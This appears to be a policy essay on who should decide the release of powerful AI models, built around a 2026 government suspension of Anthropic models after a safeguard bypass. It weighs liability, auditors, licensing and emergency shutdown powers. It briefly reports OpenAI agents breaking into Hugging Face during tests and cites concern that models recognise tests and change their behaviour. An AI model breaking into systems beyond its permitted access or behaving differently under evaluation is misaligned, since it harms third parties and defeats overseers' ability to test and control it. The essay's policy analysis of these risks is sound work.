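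These figures count flaws found, and Anthropic says the slow part is now checking them, telling the maintainers, and writing and installing repairs. That work doesn't always require a restricted model. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a product that uses the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm this prevented. Suppose partners repair 30% of the 10,000 flaws during their head start, and attackers with the same model would have found 5% of them in that time. If the flaws partners repair are independent of the flaws attackers would have found, the head start protects users against 150 flaws that attackers would otherwise have had. With 60% and 10%, the number is 600. Both pairs of figures are guesses, and a single flaw might do no damage or, like the one behind WannaCry, let an attack spread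 to hundreds of thousands of computers.

Researchers may be able to make a better estimate later. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that hides the details but will let the company prove it knew them in April. Once the details are public, researchers could check how many of those flaws attackers found independently, and how many machines were still unpatched when they did.

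The time to repair these flaws is also limited. In June, Anthropic expected that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview and might release them without safeguards. Far more attackers could then exploit any flaws that remained.

### What the suspension cost defenders

The harm from the June suspension is just as uncertain, but it was probably smaller for security teams than it first appears. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If that included Mythos Preview, Glasswing's partners still had a model that could find serious flaws, and they lost only the improvements in Mythos 5. Most of them had also had Mythos 5 for at most three days. Partners outside the approved American list, including foreign hospitals and utilities, waited longest.

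When Fable 5 was suspended, its users lost a general model for writing, research and programming. It was of little use for cyber defence because its safeguards blocked many security tasks, including harmless ones. The suspension therefore mostly disrupted people whose work had nothing to do with hacking. The new classifier's mistakes add a smaller disruption that continues after the suspension.

Companies may also have become less willing to depend on a model that a government can switch off overnight. That would lead some defenders to move to open-weight models, but there are no figures on how many have done so for this reason.

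### Was the government right to intervene?

The government had good reasons to act quickly. Researchers at a major technology company had warned it about a problem, and it had to respond before anyone could know how serious the problem was. It also had a better claim than Anthropic to represent the people a cyberattack would hurt. Anthropic could restore access later because it controlled the servers the models were on, while nobody could undo an attack on a hospital.

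Anthropic's own announcements gave officials some reason for caution. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Seven days later, it released Fable 5, which used a model of that class. It had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before, and its own staff, the US government and other outside testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Anthropic may therefore have finished the work in time, but an official who read the two announcements and then heard from Amazon could reasonably have had doubts.

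The intervention also led to a fix and gave government testers better access. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A State Department representative defended the wider policy, saying that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

Opponents object first to the evidence. Anthropic reports that it tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that's right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to another model right away and done the same thing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can easily check it, and the government hasn't published evidence against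 it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger, because they restrict foreigners and an American criminal could have used the same bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the directive would have shut out a hospital in Canada while leaving that criminal with access. Reddie adds that it is unsettled whether using a model counts as an export when its weights never leave the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of these controls.

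At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with their concerns. After the GPT-5.6 request, John Coleman of the free speech group FIRE called the government's wider pattern of actions a "power grab". Officials who can hold back a model without published criteria could punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry plausible, though there is no direct evidence that the dispute caused the June directive. The similar request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, is some evidence that it did not.

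Anthropic's position was narrower than some of its defenders'. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

A rough calculation suggests why both sides could have a point. Suppose each day of suspension does users 1 unit of harm, and a serious bypass would do 50 units a day. On 12 June, officials might have put the chance that the bypass was serious at 5%. Suspension would then have prevented 2.5 units of expected harm a day, well above the 1 unit it caused. But if other models can do the same thing, attackers will switch to them, and suspending this one might prevent only 5 of the 50 units. The expected benefit then falls to 0.25 units a day, a quarter of the harm to users.

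On these figures, officials were right to suspend access on the first evening and should have restored it as soon as they had confirmed what other models could do. Running the same requests through a few other models would probably have taken days at most. Anthropic and the government spent part of the 18 days training and testing the new classifier. That work might have justified a longer wait if the bypass had given attackers something new, but officials haven't said whether they had other evidence that it did.

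## Can the decision be divided between developers, governments and users?

When OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 to a small group first, Sam Altman accepted that powerful models need safety tests but didn't think officials should decide which organisations got access. Testing a model and choosing who can use it are different decisions, and someone who is good at one may be bad at the other. A release involves at least five separate decisions.

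| Decision | Who knows most | Who suffers from a mistake | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model at all | The developer about the model, governments about likely attackers | People in every country, whether or not they use it | The developer, where a law sets penalties |
| Who gets it | Defenders about their needs, the developer about its applicants | Defenders turned away, and victims of attackers let in | The developer, or officials if they publish their reasons |
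| With what safeguards | The developer and outside testers | Victims of misuse, and users whose harmless requests the safeguards block | The developer |
| What it may do inside an organisation | The organisation | Its patients or customers | The organisation, under the rules for its industry |
| When to stop | The developer, which sees how people use the model, and the first victims | Victims if the stop comes late, users if it was unnecessary | Whoever gives the order or fails to |

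The developer has much of the knowledge in four of the five rows, but other people suffer most of the harm in all of them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes most of these decisions at once and permanently. Most ways of sharing the decision therefore work only for models that stay on servers the developer controls.

### Developers' own policies

The simplest arrangement leaves every decision to the developer but makes it publish the rules it follows. California has required this of large developers since January 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that under Senate Bill 53 these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or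 damage. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from firms that don't comply, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

This arrangement leaves the decision with the people who know the model best, and they can act quickly. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly, which is probably more often than an agency could approve them. But a developer that writes its own rules can write weak ones. CalMatters also says California's reporting rule covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported.

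The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives their reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

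The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these firm deadlines. However, the White House statement quoted by CNA says only that the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the January date, and neither report mentions a penalty for missing it.

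A company that breaks a promise it made in public alongside its rivals at least risks embarrassment, and the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. But the four layers cover how a company checks its models, not how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back, or who should get it.

### Making the developer pay

A court can instead make a developer pay for harm after it happens. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) sets out four conditions that favor liability over regulation: the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does, it can pay for all the harm it might cause, its victims are likely to sue successfully, and lawsuits cost less to run than a regulator.

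AI developers only partly meet the first condition, because they know their models but not the attackers. The fourth condition is also doubtful. Courts usually cost less than a regulator that checks everything, because they act only when something goes wrong. But only a few firms build the strongest models, so checking all of them wouldn't cost much compared with the possible harm.

Whether the other two conditions are met depends on the kind of harm. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. Liability works fairly well in a case like that, because the developer is rich and victims can find out whose agents attacked them. It works very badly against an extortion gang using a downloaded model, because the gang is hard to find and its victims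 may never learn which model it used.

Very large harms are hard to deter through liability, even when everyone knows who caused them. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it's worth having. But a developer with $100 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $100 million, less than the safeguard costs. If victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the reduction falls to $50 million. Courts could make up for victims' uncertain chances by doubling the damages, but that doesn't help when the developer can't pay even the original damages.

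A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would make them pay for some of the risk in advance, though insurers also have limited funds. Shavell concluded that society should use liability and regulation together. California nearly did this in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have combined clearer liability with outside audits and a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A critic in Tech Policy Press complained that the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto did not seriously discuss liability.

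### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Under Ball's 2025 proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met their certifier's standards would be rewarded with protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Different certifiers could try different methods, so one bad set of rules wouldn't bind the whole industry. Ball thinks regulation should apply to companies rather than single models, since models change quickly and a company's internal practices matter too.

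California has passed two laws that also rely on outside auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes them as a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

An auditor can see things that the public can't, and it has less reason than the developer to overlook them. But it still wants developers to hire it again. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told a California senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

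Competition between auditors can make this worse. Suppose each auditor fails a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A developer that can try three auditors and keep the first pass will get a dangerous model approved almost half the time. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that one developer gets all the attempts. If the state picks a single auditor, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. If all three auditors have to approve the model, a dangerous one passes less than 1% of the time, but 27% of safe models fail.

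Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In November 2026, a panel of experts that Newsom convened suggested a more direct remedy, in which state officials would assign auditors to companies. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough. Auditors would have a right to sufficient access, which they haven't always had. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR had only limited access in a 2024 evaluation.

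Complete independence may be impossible in such a small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 report, which called for outside evaluations, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and in that role welcomed the November proposals.

Even an independent auditor needs a reliable test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that full access isn't enough if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's plan for federal rules because its audits and risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that the plan leaves out. The lack of reliable tests is probably a harder problem than auditors' incentives, because a state can change who picks the auditor much faster than researchers can invent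 a test that works. In the meantime, auditors can check who has access to the weights, whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, and whether staff followed the company's own policy.

### Government licences

Under a licensing system, nobody may release a model until an authority approves it. The United States has no such law for AI, although the export controls of June 2026 had a similar effect for 18 days. A proposed California ballot initiative would come close to licensing. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a commission would review companies' protection plans, issue or revoke yearly certificates and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities.

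A licence is the only one of these arrangements that can stop a harmful release when the developer wants to go ahead, which matters most when the release is irreversible. A government may also know things that a developer can't find out. OpenAI lists classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence among the federal government's unique advantages. The two-stage approval model needs this kind of authority to set the cap on users and judge the test.

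Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts one body could understand all the varied risks of a general-purpose technology, and he expects both the industry and its opponents to put pressure on that body. But he also thinks Mythos showed that the deregulatory approach that worked for the internet is unlikely to work for AI. He favours national transparency rules, more government testing for national security risks, and private organisations that verify developers' claims.

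A narrower licence would answer Ball's first objection. An authority that judged only whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks wouldn't have to understand its effects on schools or mortgages. But the law would still have to define which models need a licence. Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports that Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 partly because it singled out large models, when small ones could be just as dangerous. Ball adds that some thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of training. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by testing what a model can do.

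American regulators already license some AI. Rost writes that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. The agency has a procedure for devices that change after approval, so frequent updates don't necessarily rule out licensing. Rost rates its accountability as strong because it publishes summaries of its decisions, takes advice in public and can order recalls. But most of these devices did one narrow task, such as reading a scan, and none used generative AI, so the agency may not be able to judge a model that can attempt almost any task.

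Ball's second objection, about political pressure, is harder to answer. A narrow licence can still be very valuable to the firms that get it, and a company waiting for one has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials in charge.

### A power only to stop

A government could leave release to the developer and keep only the power to shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous. Newsom's panel proposed this for California. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger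 passed, and investigate afterwards what had gone wrong.

The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable autonomous agents. Outside experts would test these plans regularly. The shutdown power would therefore cover models used internally, which a licence for public release would miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

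Officials need less foresight for this than for a licence, because they can wait for evidence about a particular model. They also don't choose the model's customers, so they have fewer chances to do favours. In 1905, the Supreme Court accepted a similar division in *Jacobson*, where the state set the conditions and a local board decided when an outbreak met them.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had broader powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Developers don't need its approval to release one, but those with the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

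A stop power may be used too late. Attackers still know about any flaws a model found before it was stopped, and Al Bayan reports that California's panel admitted that disabling models already running on other people's servers would be hard. A stop power is nearly useless against open weights, so a government that relies on it still needs some way to influence whether developers publish them.

Faster reporting would help with hosted models. The panel wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days the law now allows. If the number of victims of an attack doubled every three days, there would be about 1.6 times as many after two days and 32 times as many after 15.

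Officials could also misuse the power or panic. The June suspension of Fable 5 shows how the panel's conditions might help. Under a rule requiring the least restrictive measure, officials might have asked for tighter safeguards on the model's cyber abilities and left its other uses alone. A court could have asked to see evidence that officials had described only verbally. But courts tend to defer to governments on security, and few judges could assess an AI model in a day.

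The California proposal isn't law. The panel also wanted the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design new AI. That would be a standing control on research, which the case for an emergency power doesn't automatically justify.

### Control by the organisations that use the model

A hospital or bank decides what its AI can access and do. Tam recommends that businesses restrict an AI system's permissions, prepare ways to suspend it, and check their contracts with developers for new safety duties. These decisions need the kind of local knowledge that Hayek described. A hospital's engineers know which old machine controls the oxygen supply, and no developer or ministry could keep track of that for every hospital.

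According to Rost, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, but only with written warnings about its limits. The court also ruled that the program couldn't determine a sentence. Other places restricted or dropped such programs. A central ban or mandate would have prevented these differences. But the defendants, who had the most to lose, still couldn't inspect how COMPAS reached its prediction.

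Patients are in a similar position when a hospital gives an AI too much access to its records, which Choi's model predicts it will do if it counts only its own losses. Hospitals and banks already have regulators that can make them count other people's losses. Ball accepts that rules on use have a place but thinks they aren't enough by themselves and can easily become burdensome. They also do nothing about attackers, who won't follow them. So an organisation can sensibly decide how it uses a model, but it can't make up for a bad decision about who else gets the model.

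### A few firms or one government

Some critics object to developers' control even when developers decide well. A handful of firms make choices that affect billions of people who didn't elect and can't remove them. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which requires that nobody have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. On this view, a generous firm's unchecked power is still a problem, because people depend on the firm staying generous.

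Defenders of the firms can fairly say that customers are free to go elsewhere, but the victims of a cyberattack usually aren't customers of the company whose model the attacker used. OpenAI also accepts, in its plan for federal rules, that democratic processes should settle such questions. That doesn't make everything officials do democratic, because voters can't judge a review framework that nobody has published, and a company can't contest criteria it hasn't seen.

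Central control also concentrates power that firms now share. Officials who decide who gets the best models can reward friends and keep the strongest tools for their own agencies. Government ownership would concentrate power the most. Ball argues that it would also weaken the work, since up to half of the research staff at the leading laboratories are foreigners, and a government project might not be able to employ them.

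Dividing the decision reduces both dangers, though it doesn't remove them. If officials set the safety standard and developers choose the customers, a company can't declare its own model safe enough, and officials can't choose which hospitals get it. This works only if the standard is public and someone outside the agency can overrule a decision. Dividing the decision also takes longer, and each extra party with a veto makes a good release more likely to be blocked, as happened with the ten laboratories that all had to agree.

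### Which government should act

States can try different rules and learn from each other. In 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, California's expert report argued that carefully targeted state rules could protect residents without creating a patchwork of inconsistent laws. Congress hasn't passed any of the bipartisan bills Tam describes, which include audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, so for now the only binding American rules on catastrophic AI risk are state rules.

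The experiment may be less informative than its supporters hope. CalMatters describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's, and catastrophes are so rare that no state could show it had prevented more of them than its neighbour. States could still learn what audits cost and how many incidents companies report. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but leaves outsiders with less to learn from.

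State rules also affect people in other states. If California ordered a San Francisco company to shut down a model everywhere, hospitals in Ohio would lose it too, and their patients have no vote in California. But if California had no such power and no other government acted, people in Ohio could be harmed by a model that California's officials knew was dangerous. Oates's rule gives a decision to the lowest level of government that covers everyone the decision benefits or harms, so the power to order an emergency stop should belong to a national government at least. Rules for a school or a county hospital can stay with the state.

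A national government has jurisdiction over more of the effects and can draw on intelligence agencies, but it answers only to its own citizens. When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June, it approved American organisations first, while foreign hospitals and utilities waited. The European Commission covers 27 countries, which shows that governments can share this kind of power. But it can only keep a model off the European market, and an attacker elsewhere could still use that model against a European hospital.

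Only an international body would have jurisdiction everywhere a release has effects, and none has the power to decide on releases. If such a body worked by consensus, any member could block a decision, and a government whose laboratories were ahead would have good reason to do so. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct the wording of a rule on intrusion software. That would be far too slow for a decision on a particular model, because an open-weight equivalent may follow within months.

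Governments could divide this work too. A ban on a particular model works only if almost every country takes part, because a single country that refuses can publish the weights for everyone. Sharing test results and warnings about attacks is useful even among a few countries, and a country that stays out does little damage to the rest.
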